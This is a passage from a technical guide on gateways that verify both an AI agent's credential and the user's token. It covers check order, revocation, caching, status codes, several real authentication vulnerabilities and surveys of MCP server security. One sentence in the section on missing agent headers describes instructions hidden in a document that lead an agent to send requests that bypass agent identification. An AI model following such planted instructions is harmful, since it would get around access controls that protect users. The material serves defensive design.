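Changing the order of the checks can change i\*, the first check that fails, but not Allow(r). Zhu and colleagues use i\* to choose the error code and recommend a fixed order so that the same bad request always gets the same code. A gateway can still verify both tokens in parallel if it waits for both results and reports the failure that comes first in the fixed order.

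The pair check has to come after both token checks because it uses claims from both tokens. If it ran first, a stranger could send forged tokens for "alice" and a series of agents. The gateway would return 403 for each agent that may not act for her, and 401 from the later signature check for each agent that may. The stranger could use the difference to find out which agents Alice uses.

The policy call has to come last because its answer is only useful if the agent and user identities are genuine and their pairing is permitted. A gateway could start the call early and discard the answer if another check failed, but the policy engine's log would then contain decisions about people who never made a request.

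| Order | Necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete gateway-only headers before any component uses them | yes | the policy engine or a service could trust a false name |
| Find the route before looking for missing credentials | yes | routes require different credentials |
| Verify both tokens before the pair check | yes | the pair check uses their claims |
| Verify the agent before the user | usually no | both must pass |
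| Run the pair check before looking up revocation | no | both must pass, but the pair check is usually cheaper |
| Finish steps 1 to 8 before the policy call | yes | the engine can't verify the names itself |

### Reasons to check the agent first

One reason to check the agent first is to avoid token lookups for unknown callers. Suppose Alice's token were an opaque string instead of a JWT, so the gateway had to validate it with the login server at login.example.com. If a stranger sent 1,000 requests a second with invented tokens, the gateway would make 1,000 lookups a second if it checked the user first, but it could refuse them all without contacting the login server if it checked the agent's signature first.

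When both tokens are JWTs, the wrong order wastes only a fraction of a millisecond, because the gateway can check both signatures with stored keys. The procedure above also leaves revocation lookups until step 7, after the gateway has rejected unknown callers. If only the agent's token is opaque, checking the user's token first is faster. This could well happen, since Zhu and colleagues recommend opaque tokens for agents. The more general rule is to run local checks before those that need a network call.

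A better argument applies when the rules for users depend on the agent. Suppose a contractor also sends agents to the gateway, and they may act only for people who sign in at the contractor's own login server. The gateway could choose the list of user issuers from the verified agent:

```
agent = verify(tokens["agent"], AGENT_ISSUERS)
allowed = USER_ISSUERS_FOR[(agent["iss"], agent["sub"])]
user = verify(tokens["user"], allowed)
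```

Here the gateway has to check the agent first because the developer wrote the second check to use the result of the first. The gateway would accept the same requests if it instead accepted users from either login server in step 5 and compared the agent with the user's issuer in the pair check.

Checking the agent first also makes the log more useful, which is probably the best reason to do it when the rules don't require it. If the user assertion fails after the agent credential has passed, the gateway can log which agent sent the bad assertion, and that agent's developer can usually fix the problem. If the gateway checks the user first, the log might show only that somebody sent an expired token for Alice.

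### What the standards say about order

None of the specifications discussed here requires a gateway to verify the agent and the user in a particular order. For a single JWT, Jones and colleagues say that the order of validation steps matters only if one step depends on another's output, and that the JWT must be rejected if any step fails. The token exchange standard requires the authorization server to validate both tokens but doesn't specify which comes first. Jiang and colleagues present their steps for several credentials in a "natural order" but allow a gateway to mix them, run them in parallel or stop early if the visible result is the same.

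One text, IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026), does prescribe an order for checking revocation. It describes a compressed list in which an issuer publishes the status of many tokens. Each token contains the list's address and the token's position in the list, where 0 means valid, 1 means revoked and 2 means suspended. The recipient must validate the token itself before evaluating its status. If the token is invalid, the recipient normally must not download the list.

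The rule also protects the gateway. A forger can put any address in a token, so a gateway that downloaded the list first would contact a server the forger chose. The `jku` header poses the same danger. The standards-track draft is with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, so anyone building a gateway that uses these lists should treat the order as settled.

Zhu and colleagues prescribe a longer sequence, but for only one credential. The server authenticates the caller, checks its network address, applies rate limits, and then checks scopes, policy and the tenant boundary. In agentgateway, rate limiting comes after the policy call, so requests that the policy engine denies don't count against the limit. An agent with valid tokens could send thousands of forbidden requests, each of which triggers a policy call. The phase before route selection doesn't support rate limits, so a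 limiter in front of the gateway may be the simplest remedy.

agentgateway's rules can also cause trouble for two-token designs. If two policies in the same phase both configure JWT authentication, only the one with higher precedence takes effect. A developer who wrote one policy for agents and another for users might think that both were running. Putting the agent's policy before route selection and the user's policy after it should avoid this. The developer would still need to confirm that both sets of claims reach the policy engine.

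### Valid, invalid and indeterminate results

A check can also be inconclusive. Suppose the gateway queries login.example.com to find out whether Alice's token is still active, and the server doesn't respond. The gateway has confirmed that the signature is valid and that the token hasn't expired, but it can't tell whether someone has revoked it.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues use three results: valid, invalid and indeterminate. A result is indeterminate if the gateway can't reach the verifier, doesn't know which verifier to use or can't identify the type of credential.

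If the gateway treated a token as valid whenever the verifier was unreachable, an attacker could get around revocation. After an administrator revoked a stolen token, the thief could flood the login server with traffic until it stopped responding, and the gateway would accept the token again. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of mistake the most likely failure in systems with several credentials. Their draft forbids any policy from treating an indeterminate result as valid.

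Treating it as invalid is safer but causes different problems. The gateway would report Alice's token as bad, and the agent would try to get a new one from a server that was already failing. The log would also show a rejected token instead of an outage. A separate result lets the gateway return a 503 status, which means the service is temporarily unavailable.

To combine several results, the gateway can rank invalid lowest, indeterminate next and valid highest, and take the lowest:

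| Agent token | User assertion | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| valid | valid | valid |
| valid | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| indeterminate | invalid | invalid |
| invalid | valid | invalid |

The third row is invalid because no later answer about the agent could make the request acceptable.

Under the draft, when a result is indeterminate, a policy can refuse the request, allow it with constraints, ask for another credential or hold it for review. For high-risk requests, the draft requires a default other than "allow". During a short outage, for example, a company might let Alice's agent read reports but not approve them.

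An exception like this is reasonable only for step 7, where the gateway has already verified the signature but doesn't have the revocation status. If it can't get the key to check the signature in step 4 or 5, it has no evidence that the token is genuine, and it should refuse even a harmless request. The status list draft is stricter about revocation than Jiang and colleagues, and says the recipient should reject the token if it can't complete the status check.

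### How long does the pair last?

At second 1,000 Alice's request arrives. The agent's token expires at second 1,500 and the user assertion at second 1,200. The gateway needs both, so the pair lapses at the earlier time:

```
min(1500, 1200) = 1200
```

Revocation results have a lifetime too. Jiang and colleagues give each result a `fresh-until` time, after which it becomes indeterminate. Suppose the gateway keeps the login server's answers for 60 seconds and, to keep the example simple, looks up only Alice's token. Without the 60-second allowance for clock differences, a series of requests would go like this:

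| Second | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | both tokens pass; the login server confirms that Alice's is active | allowed |
| 1,050 | the gateway reuses the answer | allowed |
| 1,100 | the answer is stale and the login server doesn't respond | 503 |
| 1,150 | the login server responds; the new answer lasts until 1,210 | allowed |
| 1,200 | the user assertion has expired | 401 |
| 1,205 | the agent sends a new user assertion that expires at 1,800 | allowed |
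| 1,500 | the agent's token has expired | 401 |

At second 1,200 the gateway still has a fresh answer that Alice's token is active, but the token's expiry time takes precedence. The status list draft has the same rule. After the agent gets a new user assertion, the pair is valid until second 1,500, because the agent's token now expires first.

Some gateways save time by caching the final answer for a pair of tokens and skipping all the checks on the next request, which can accidentally extend access. If this gateway cached its answer at second 1,000 for five minutes, it would accept the pair until second 1,300, which is 100 seconds past the `expires` value in the identity record. The cached answer should expire no later than that value, and earlier if a revocation result becomes stale.

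A gateway that caches only the policy engine's answer can apply it to the wrong agent. agentgateway's *External authorization* warns that the cache key, which determines when two requests count as the same, must include every property the engine uses to decide. Its example key contains the method, the path and the `Authorization` header. If the agent's token were in another header, all agents making the same request with Alice's token would share a key. An answer that allowed the expenses agent could then let through a travel agent that the policy forbids. Adding the agent's verified issuer and subject to the key would prevent this.

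A long download can also outlast the token pair. If Alice's agent starts one at second 1,199, the gateway has checked everything correctly even if the download ends at second 1,230. But if a connection stays open for hours, the gateway should repeat the checks or close the connection when the pair expires.

### Gateways that let requests skip a check

The safest code doesn't help if a setting turns it off. agentgateway's *JWT authentication* describes three modes, which have these effects:

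| Request | Strict | Optional (the default) | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid token | continues | continues | continues |
| No token | rejected | continues | continues |
| Invalid token | rejected | rejected | continues |

Optional mode suits a route that serves both signed-in users and the public. On an agent route, it rejects a forged token but admits a request with no token, so the policy engine has to handle the missing identity. A rule that requires a particular user would probably deny the request, while a rule that allows every `GET` to `/reports` would let the caller read the data.

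Permissive mode never rejects a request and leaves the decision to later steps. It can help during a trial, when an administrator wants to see who would fail before turning on enforcement. For the expenses route, the gateway should use strict mode for both tokens.

Even in strict mode, agentgateway accepts any audience if the list of audiences is empty or missing. Through version 1.4, it also accepted tokens with no `aud` or `iss` claim when the administrator had configured the corresponding audience or issuer. Version 1.5 rejects these tokens, so anyone evaluating an existing gateway should check which version it runs.

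agentgateway also removes a token from the request after validating it, so that the service behind the gateway doesn't receive it. This can break a later step. A token exchange needs the original token, and so does a gateway that compares its hash with the one in a Workload Proof Token. The `preserveToken` setting keeps the token in the request for those steps, but the developer then has to make sure that the gateway removes it before forwarding.

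Agent Assembly's *Agent-to-Agent Identity (Zero-trust A2A)* describes a gateway for calls between agents that checks credentials before evaluating any policy rule. For a registered agent, the gateway denies a request with an empty token and gives the reason "missing credential token". If the token doesn't match the registered one, the reason is "credential token mismatch".

Agent Assembly skips the identity check for unregistered agents and lets the policy engine decide, so that small test setups work without a registry. In production, this exception would let a caller avoid the check by inventing a name such as "expenses-agent-2". Also, if an administrator removed the real expenses agent from the registry to block it, the gateway would stop checking tokens for that name, and anyone could use the name. To close this gap, the policy engine would have to deny every unregistered agent. It is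 simpler for the gateway to refuse them in step 4 and use a separate configuration for tests.

The check also does not always verify which agent is calling. When one agent calls a tool that another agent provides, the token in the request belongs to the agent providing the tool. That agent names the caller in the `caller_agent_id` field, and the gateway has no credential to verify the name. A dishonest tool provider could therefore name any agent as the caller. The gateway in the running example avoids this problem because the agent that makes the request presents its own credential.

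### How Kubernetes checks impersonation

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has a similar order of checks built in. An authenticated program can ask to act as a user by putting the user's name in an `Impersonate-User` header. If the expenses agent were such a program and named Alice, the Kubernetes server would follow the order in Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*:

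1. Authenticate the expenses agent with its own credential.
2. Check that the agent may impersonate Alice.
3. Replace the agent's identity in the request with Alice's.
4. Decide whether Alice may perform the action.

The second step is a pair check, which has to come before the third because if the server replaced the identity first, it would be checking whether Alice may impersonate herself. According to *API impersonation*, a page in the documentation for OpenShift, which builds on Kubernetes, a failed check produces a 403.

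Kubernetes doesn't require a token from Alice, so she may know nothing about the request. The only protection is the check that the agent has permission to impersonate her. With the older `impersonate` permission, the agent can do anything that Alice can. A newer feature, constrained impersonation, is in beta and on by default in version 1.36. It requires one permission to impersonate a particular user and another to perform particular actions while doing so. An administrator could let the agent impersonate Alice only to list reports, and the server would still check that Alice herself may list them.

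The newer, narrower permissions don't limit a program that still has the broad `impersonate` permission, because Kubernetes falls back to `impersonate` when the constrained check fails. An administrator who adds a narrow permission therefore also has to remove `impersonate`. The server counts impersonation attempts by mode, and the count for `legacy` mode can show whether programs still rely on `impersonate`.

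### Status codes and log entries

A client that receives a 401 may succeed with a new credential, but a new token won't help after a 403. The gateway can return a 400 for duplicate headers, because the request is malformed, and a 503 when a check returns no result.

| Step | Failure | Status | Reason in the log | Verified names in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The path has no entry in the configuration | 403 | `unknown_route` | none |
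| 3 | No agent credential | 401 | `agent_token_missing` | none |
| 3 | No user assertion | 401 | `user_token_missing` | none |
| 3 | Two `Authorization` headers | 400 | `duplicate_credential` | none |
| 3 | A token in the wrong header | 401 | `misplaced_credential` | none |
| 4 | Agent token forged, expired or for another audience | 401 | `agent_token_invalid` | none |
| 5 | User assertion forged, expired or for another audience | 401 | `user_token_invalid` | agent |
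| 4 or 5 | The gateway can't get the issuer's keys | 503 | `keys_unavailable` | agent, if it has passed |
| 6 | The agent may not act for this user, or the tokens don't belong together | 403 | `pair_refused` | both |
| 7 | The issuer has revoked a token | 401 | `token_revoked` | both |
| 7 | An administrator has suspended the agent or the user | 403 | `account_suspended` | both |
| 7 | The status server doesn't respond | 503 | `status_unknown` | both |
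| 9 | The policy engine denies the request | 403 | `policy_denied` | both |
| 9 | The policy engine doesn't respond | 503 | `policy_unavailable` | both |

The last row needs a time limit. agentgateway waits two seconds for the policy engine by default. When it calls the engine over plain HTTP, it allows the request only if the engine returns a status code from 200 to 299.

With two tokens, the agent can't determine from a bare 401 which one to replace. Claude Tag, for example, requests a new agent token after a 401, which wouldn't help if Alice's assertion had expired. The response should therefore include a short reason. In Microsoft's guide to validating agents' tokens, the service returns a 401 with the reason for the failure.

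The log can contain more detail than the response. When the expenses agent uses the token that it found in the calendar agent's log, the gateway could record:

```
{
  "time": "2026-04-02T09:04:00Z",
  "request": "GET /reports",
  "status": 403,
  "reason": "pair_refused",
  "agent": "https://agents.example.net expenses-agent",
  "user": "https://login.example.com alice",
  "user_token_client": "calendar-agent",
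  "user_token_jti": "a41c07"
}
```

The `user_token_client` field shows an investigator where the token came from, and the serial number identifies the token to revoke. The entry contains neither token, so someone who reads this log can't repeat the attack.

If the agent credential fails, the gateway has no verified agent name to log. Agent Assembly stores the name from the request as `claimed_agent_id` and records whether the request included a token. Without the word "claimed", an investigator might blame the expenses agent for a stranger's forgery. An attacker could fill the disk by sending millions of bad requests if each one created a log entry. Zhu and colleagues allow a gateway to count these failures without logging each one, but they require an entry for every decision about an authenticated caller.

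## What goes wrong when only one credential is verified

Several real systems have verified one identity in a request and accepted the other without proof. This fault can go unnoticed for a long time because honest callers supply the right name, so every legitimate request works.

### Caller proved, user not: Microsoft's actor tokens

Microsoft's cloud services call each other on behalf of users. For example, when an administrator creates certain groups through Exchange, the mail service, Exchange has to update the company's directory in the administrator's name. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes the *actor tokens* that Exchange got for such calls from Entra, Microsoft's login service. Entra's signature on the actor token proved that the caller was Exchange. Exchange then placed the actor token inside a second JWT that named the user but had no signature.

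One recipient was the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface to the directory. Suppose it received an actor token from one company's tenant inside a statement that named a user in another company's. It had this evidence:

| Statement in the request | Proof |
|---|---|
| The caller is Exchange | Entra's signature |
| Exchange got its token in tenant A | Entra's signature |
| The request concerns tenant B | none |
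| The user is Alice | none |

Even within one tenant, the design relied on Exchange to name the right user. Anyone who obtained an actor token could name any user in that tenant for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke the token. Conditional Access, the rules a company uses to restrict sign-ins, had no effect on it.

With CVE-2025-55241, the attack was no longer limited to one tenant. The old interface verified Entra's signature but didn't check that the signed token and the unsigned statement named the same tenant. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Admin, who controls the whole tenant. He believes this would have worked against every tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. As with Claude Tag's shared issuer, a genuine signature showed only that some customer had obtained the token.

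The missing comparison takes one line:

```
require(tenant_of(actor_token) == tenant_of(user_statement))
```

This would have confined a misused token to the tenant it came from, but the user's name would still have been unverified. To verify it, the interface would have needed a user assertion signed by the login server. In the running example, the equivalent mistake would be to verify the expenses agent's token and then take "alice" from a plain header.

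Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on July 17 and confirmed on July 23 that it had resolved the issue. On August 6 it stopped issuing actor tokens for the old interface to anyone using credentials stored on a service's account in a customer's tenant, so essentially only Microsoft's internal services could still get them. It issued the CVE on September 4. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response team told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had changed the faulty validation code, sped up the retirement of the old protocol and found no evidence of abuse.

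Customers had little way to check that last point themselves. Entra kept no log when it issued an actor token, and the old interface didn't log individual calls, so an intruder who only read data left no trace. Changes usually produced an audit entry, but it confusingly combined the administrator's user name with Exchange's display name. Mollema published a search for that combination. Separate fields for the user and the calling service would have made the entry clearer.

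An error message also revealed the fault. Mollema expected the interface to deny access when the tenants didn't match, but it returned an error saying that the user didn't exist in the other tenant. The interface had evidently accepted the token and then looked up the user. A developer who sends a gateway a token from the wrong tenant and gets "unknown user" back has reason to suspect the same gap.

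### Caller proved, user not: a user ID in a header

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, also has an option that leaves the user unverified. By default, a caller signs each request with its AWS credentials. If the agent needs a particular person's OAuth tokens, for example to open her files in Google Drive, the caller can name her in the `X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id` header. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that AgentCore doesn't verify this value against an authenticated user.

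AWS says it offers the header for companies that need to pass through their own user identifiers and for developers who want to try the service before they have a token from a login server. For production systems with a login server, AWS recommends a JWT. AgentCore validates the JWT's issuer, signature and expiry time.

Suppose Alice's employer builds a web portal for a hosted agent. The portal signs employees in correctly but takes the user ID from a field in the browser's request. Bob changes the field to "alice", and the agent can then fetch the tokens stored for Alice. AgentCore accepts the request because the portal made the call and has permission to specify the user.

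A caller needs the permission `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser` to use the header, in addition to the ordinary `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime`. AWS recommends four controls:

- Give the extra permission only to trusted callers, and only for particular agent runtimes.
- Take the user ID from the authenticated caller's session or token, never from a value that the client supplies.
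- Log the authenticated caller together with the user ID, and monitor these calls in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.
- Explicitly deny the permission for runtimes that don't need the header.

Only the second control would stop Bob. The permission restricts who may name a user, but AWS doesn't describe a way to restrict which users a trusted caller may name. The audit log might not reveal the problem either. If the portal uses one AWS role for all employees, the entry for Bob's request contains the portal's role and "alice", just like an entry for Alice's own request. The portal therefore has to log its signed-in user next to the ID it sends, so that an entry with "bob" in one field and "alice" in the other would expose the fault.

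An AgentCore runtime accepts either AWS signatures or JWTs, not both. After switching to JWTs, it can verify the user and compare `client_id` with a list of allowed clients, but the `client_id` claim doesn't prove which program is sending the token. AWS lets an administrator restrict a runtime to requests that came through a particular AgentCore gateway, and the gateway is then the natural place to verify which agent is calling.

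### Caller proved, user not: someone else's session

An MCP server may give a client a session ID so that later requests continue the same session. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* describes a flaw in the MCP Python SDK, a library for building such servers. The library looked up the session by its ID alone and didn't check that the user in the current token was the user who had opened the session. If Bob found Alice's session ID in a log, he could use his own valid token to send messages in her session.

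Checking Bob's token more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with it. The server has to store the verified identities when the session opens and compare them on every request. For a gateway that verifies both credentials, the comparison would be:

```
session = SESSIONS[session_id]
require(session["user"] == (user["iss"], user["sub"]))
require(session["agent"] == (agent["iss"], agent["sub"]))
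```

Without the last line, another agent that Alice uses could continue a session that the expenses agent opened. The fault appears in a log that records verified identities as one session ID with two users or two agents.

### User proved, agent not: the missing agent header

TrueFoundry's gateway treats a request without the agent header as an ordinary call from the user, so it skips the delegation checks and doesn't attribute the call to an agent.

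If the gateway accepts requests that carry only a user token, a company can adopt agent tokens gradually. With forty agents, it can add the header to one at a time while the rest keep working, and no service behind the gateway has to change. Some requests should also carry only a user token. When Jane asks the planner agent to summarize her tickets, she calls it herself, so there is no agent to identify until the planner makes its own call. A gateway that required an agent token on every request would reject hers.

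The gateway can restrict an agent only when the agent identifies itself. Suppose the expenses agent can use the expense service but not payroll, while Alice can use both. Carol can also use the expense service, but she doesn't have the Agent Access role, so the agent isn't allowed to act for her.

| Request from the expenses agent | With the agent header | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's March reports | allowed | allowed |
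| Read Alice's payslips | refused | allowed |
| Read Carol's reports with Carol's token | refused | allowed |
| Read Alice's reports after an administrator has deleted the agent | refused | allowed |

The header that identifies the agent can go missing without anyone intending harm. A proxy may drop headers it doesn't recognize. A developer who gets a 403 may find that removing the header makes the error disappear, and conclude that he has fixed a bug. TrueFoundry's error message shows whether the gateway refused the user or the agent, which makes that shortcut easier to find. An attacker could also hide instructions in a document that lead an agent to send its own request without the header, if the agent can run code and read the user's token.

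Requiring an agent credential on every agent route closes most of this gap, but not if people have a route of their own to the same data, because an agent that holds Alice's token can call that route instead. The route for people therefore needs a rule that refuses a user token issued to an agent when it arrives alone. Using the `LOGIN_CLIENT` table from the pair check, the rule could be:

```
AGENT_CLIENTS = set(LOGIN_CLIENT.values())

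def check_user_alone(user):
    require(user["client_id"] not in AGENT_CLIENTS)
```

Alice's token has "expenses-agent" as its `client_id`, so the gateway would refuse it without the agent's credential. A token she got by signing in to the expense website would still work without that credential.

This rule fails if the website passes its own token to the agent, because `client_id` then identifies the website. The website would do better to exchange the token for one that names the agent in `act`. Binding the website's token to a key in Alice's browser would also work, since the agent couldn't use a copy.

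A company can still introduce the rule gradually. At first, the gateway only logs each request that fails `check_user_alone` and lets it continue. The log shows which agents still need the header. After, say, two weeks without an entry, the administrator can start refusing such requests. Any later refusal means an agent has stopped identifying itself. The log won't include agents that use a website's token, so an administrator should also look for activity that no person could produce, such as several hundred reports opened overnight.

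### A token from an unknown issuer

A gateway can also go wrong when it combines the results of several checks. Version 1.17.0 of Envoy, an open-source proxy that can validate JWTs in front of other services, let through tokens from issuers it didn't recognize. *CVE-2021-21378 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains how this happened.

Envoy's `allow_missing` setting accepts a request with no token but should reject one with a bad token, much like agentgateway's optional mode. An administrator can combine it with other conditions under `requires_any`, which accepts a request if any one of them holds. For example, a route might accept either a valid token from login.example.com or no token. When a token came from an issuer that wasn't in the list, Envoy correctly produced an "unknown issuer" error, but the code that combined the results then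 changed this error to "token missing", and `allow_missing` accepted the request.

| Request | Intended result | Result in version 1.17.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No token | accepted | accepted |
| Valid token from `https://login.example.com` | accepted | accepted |
| Forged token with `https://login.example.com` as its issuer | rejected | rejected |
| Any token with `https://evil.example` as its issuer | rejected | accepted |

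Envoy would have let the attacker through even without a token, so the danger was probably in the services behind it. A service that assumed Envoy had verified every token it passed on could read "alice" from the attacker's token and give him her reports. NVD notes that the effect depends on the configuration, and that an attacker might be able to change data that the token protected.

Envoy's developers introduced the mistake on November 12, 2020, in a change meant to fix another problem with `allow_missing`. Envoy's detailed logs showed a request arriving with a token, then failing validation because the token was supposedly missing. The developers corrected the mistake in version 1.17.1 by giving "unknown issuer" priority over "token missing", and the database published its entry in March 2021. Current versions of Envoy don't have the flaw, but a developer who writes similar code could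 easily repeat it. A safe rule is to report a token as missing only if the request contains no token.

### A token for another service

Recent software has also accepted valid tokens issued for a different application. OSV's *CVE-2026-14541* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in version 1.4.0 of Google's mcp-toolbox, which gives agents access to databases. The flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. If an administrator turned on Google login for MCP but configured neither an audience nor a client ID, the toolbox skipped the audience check for opaque tokens and accepted any valid Google access token. The operator of an unrelated application could therefore use its own users' tokens to reach data through the toolbox.

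An administrator can close this gap by configuring the audience. A safer design would refuse to start without one, because an empty setting causes no errors in normal use. agentgateway has the same weakness when its list of audiences is empty.

The name of a library class can also be misleading. Vulners, a search service for security flaws, lists CVE-2026-50627 in Apache CXF, a Java framework for web services. CXF's `JwtAccessTokenValidator` class didn't validate the `aud` claim, so a token for one service also worked at another. A developer reviewing code that used this class could reasonably have assumed from its name that it checked the claim.

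Sometimes the token issuer causes the problem. Under the MCP specification, a client uses the `resource` parameter to name the server it wants to call, and the token should then be valid only there. NVD's *CVE-2025-69196* describes how FastMCP, a framework for building MCP applications, did not respect this parameter before version 2.14.2 and instead issued each token for a general base address. If an expense server and a payroll server shared the address https://tools.example.com, their tokens would have the same audience, so neither server could detect a token meant for the other by checking the audience.

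A gateway can expose all three faults by logging the audience of every token it accepts. Every logged audience should be the gateway's own address. In the FastMCP case, the audience would match the configuration but be too general, so someone also has to check that no other server uses the same value.

### How common are missing checks?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often MCP servers or gateways skip the issuer or audience check. Several studies of related problems suggest that many servers fail at more basic things.

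Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, identified 7,973 live servers by searching two search engines for internet-connected machines and sending each candidate an MCP handshake. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The nine types cover how clients register and obtain tokens, but not whether a server checks the issuer or audience of the tokens it receives. The 119 servers weren't a random sample, because the team chose ones that let clients register automatically. The most common flaw, found on 114 of them, was in that registration.

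*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55% rather than 40.55%, because a server that requires an API key lacks OAuth but still authenticates its callers. The remaining difference may come from how the two studies found their servers, since Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories.

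The closest measurement of how often servers fail to verify the agent comes from *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 6,137 MCP servers with a tool that traces the code from a tool call to a sensitive operation and looks for an authorization check between them. They also called some servers to test whether an earlier authorization still worked. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either had no authorization or stored an authorization and reused it for later calls. If the expenses agent obtained access to such a server, a travel agent that connected later would have the same access. Because the figure includes servers with no authorization at all, it overstates how many verify the user but not the agent.

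Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for faults including token passthrough, in which a server forwards its caller's credential to another service. If that credential is an access token with a single audience, either the server or the service behind it is accepting a token meant for the other. The scanner flagged 98 servers (0.68%) for token passthrough. Kraishan checked 42 of the findings by hand and judged 33 correct, which lowers the estimate to 0.54%.

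The true rate could be several times higher than 0.54%. When Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, two had faults, both token passthrough. That is 1.7% of those files, and a server usually has many files. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that 0.54% is a minimum.

*Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026) gives the largest numbers. Dreyer is an engineer at Arcade, which sells software for running MCP servers and so benefits if customers think building one correctly is hard. In Arcade's analysis of 41,924 servers, 94% failed at least one requirement of the MCP specification. The talk reports that 22% failed the requirement on 401 responses, but gives no figure for issuer or audience checks. It also reports that the official MCP test suite checked authorization only in clients. A server could therefore pass the suite in April 2026 even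 if it accepted tokens meant for other services.

An outside researcher would have trouble directly testing whether a server checks a token's audience, because the test requires a genuine token from an issuer the server trusts, made for a different recipient. Anyone with a Google account can get such a token if the server trusts Google, but usually only an insider can if the server trusts a company's private login server. Reading the source code isn't enough either, because the check may depend on a setting, as it did in mcp-toolbox.

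## What the policy engine and the services behind the gateway receive

The policy engine can't verify identities itself, so its answer depends on the record that the gateway builds from the two verified tokens. For Alice's request at 09:01, the record could be:

```
{
  "user": {
    "issuer": "https://login.example.com",
    "subject": "alice",
    "tenant": "example-corp"
  },
  "agent": {
    "issuer": "https://agents.example.net",
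    "subject": "expenses-agent",
    "tenant": "example-corp"
  },
  "action": "reports:read",
  "resource": {
    "type": "expense-report",
    "owner": "alice",
    "month": "2026-03",
    "tenant": "example-corp"
  },
  "expires": 1775121000,
  "request_id": "r-5821"
}
```

Each issuer in the running example serves one company, so the gateway can take the tenants from its own configuration. With a shared issuer like Claude Tag's, the gateway would take the tenant from a verified claim. A rule can then require all three tenants to match. The `expires` value is the earlier of the two tokens' expiry times.

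The gateway has to work out the action and the resource from the request. For an ordinary web request, the method and path are usually enough. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to the same address, so the gateway has to read the tool's name and arguments from the message. Ownership can be harder to establish. `GET /reports?month=2026-03` returns the caller's own reports, so the owner is Alice, but the path `/reports/5120` doesn't show whose report it is. Either the gateway has to look up the owner or the expense service has to check it later, because an owner named by the agent in an argument isn't proof of ownership.

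### Why the record has no raw claims

The gateway should translate both tokens' claims into a common layout before adding them to the record. Copying the claims unchanged would be easier, but every policy rule would then depend on how each issuer arranges its tokens. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the exchanged token has the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of the token exchange standard. With that token, a rule that lets the party in `sub` read its own reports would apply to the agent's reports instead of the user's. Translation means that only the gateway's configuration has to change when an issuer uses a different layout.

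Claims can also be out of date. Red Hat's tokens include a list of the user's departments. If Alice's employer moved her out of finance at 09:03, a token issued at 09:00 would still list finance until 09:10. It is better for the engine to use current directory data. *OPA for Protecting AI Agents and Agentic Stacks* argues that a change in a user's rights should affect the next decision, and that engines that download new data at intervals are too slow for this. OPA, or Open Policy Agent, is a widely used open-source policy engine.

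The record should also leave out the tokens themselves, because an engine that logs its inputs would otherwise store working credentials. The remaining fields are useful in a log. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires audit entries to include the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, an identifier that links related requests, and any risk assessment that affected the decision.

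### The overlap between two sets of rights

The engine needs a rule for combining what Alice may do with what the agent may do. Red Hat uses the intersection:

```
effective permissions = user's departments ∩ agent's capabilities
```

The demonstration has its own Alice, Bob and Carol, and an agent called `summarizer-tech` that may read finance and engineering documents.

| User | Departments | Overlap with `summarizer-tech` |
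|---|---|---|
| Alice | engineering, finance | engineering, finance |
| Bob | finance, admin | finance |
| Carol | HR | none |

Bob can open three of the five documents in the demonstration: the financial report, the admin policies and a public summary. Through `summarizer-tech` he can open only two, because the agent has no admin rights. Another agent, `reviewer-general`, can read every department's documents, but it can't show Bob the HR guidelines because Bob has no HR rights.

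For a single request, taking the intersection means that both parties must have the right. In simplified Python:

```
def allow(r):
    agent_id = (r["agent"]["issuer"], r["agent"]["subject"])
    return (
        r["user"]["tenant"] == r["agent"]["tenant"] == r["resource"]["tenant"]
        and r["action"] in user_rights(r["user"], r["resource"])
        and r["action"] in AGENT_RIGHTS.get(agent_id, set())
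    )
```

An agent that isn't in `AGENT_RIGHTS` has no rights. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a newly deployed agent called `summarizer-everything`, which, despite its name, has no rights until an administrator adds some to the policy. An administrator can also narrow an agent's rights by changing one line of the policy, without redeploying the agent.

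The engine needs the whole intersection, rather than a yes or no, when the gateway has to obtain a credential for an outside service. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that does this for files in Amazon S3. When the demonstration's Alice uses `summarizer-tech`, the process is:

1. The gateway validates her exchanged token and identifies both parties.
2. OPA computes the intersection, which is engineering and finance.
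3. The gateway asks AWS for temporary credentials, with a session policy that covers only the engineering and finance folders.
4. The agent reads the files with those credentials, which last 15 minutes. AWS denies any request outside the two folders.

Carol's intersection with `summarizer-tech` is empty, so the gateway returns a 403 at step 2 and never contacts AWS. The agent gets no credential it could leak or misuse.

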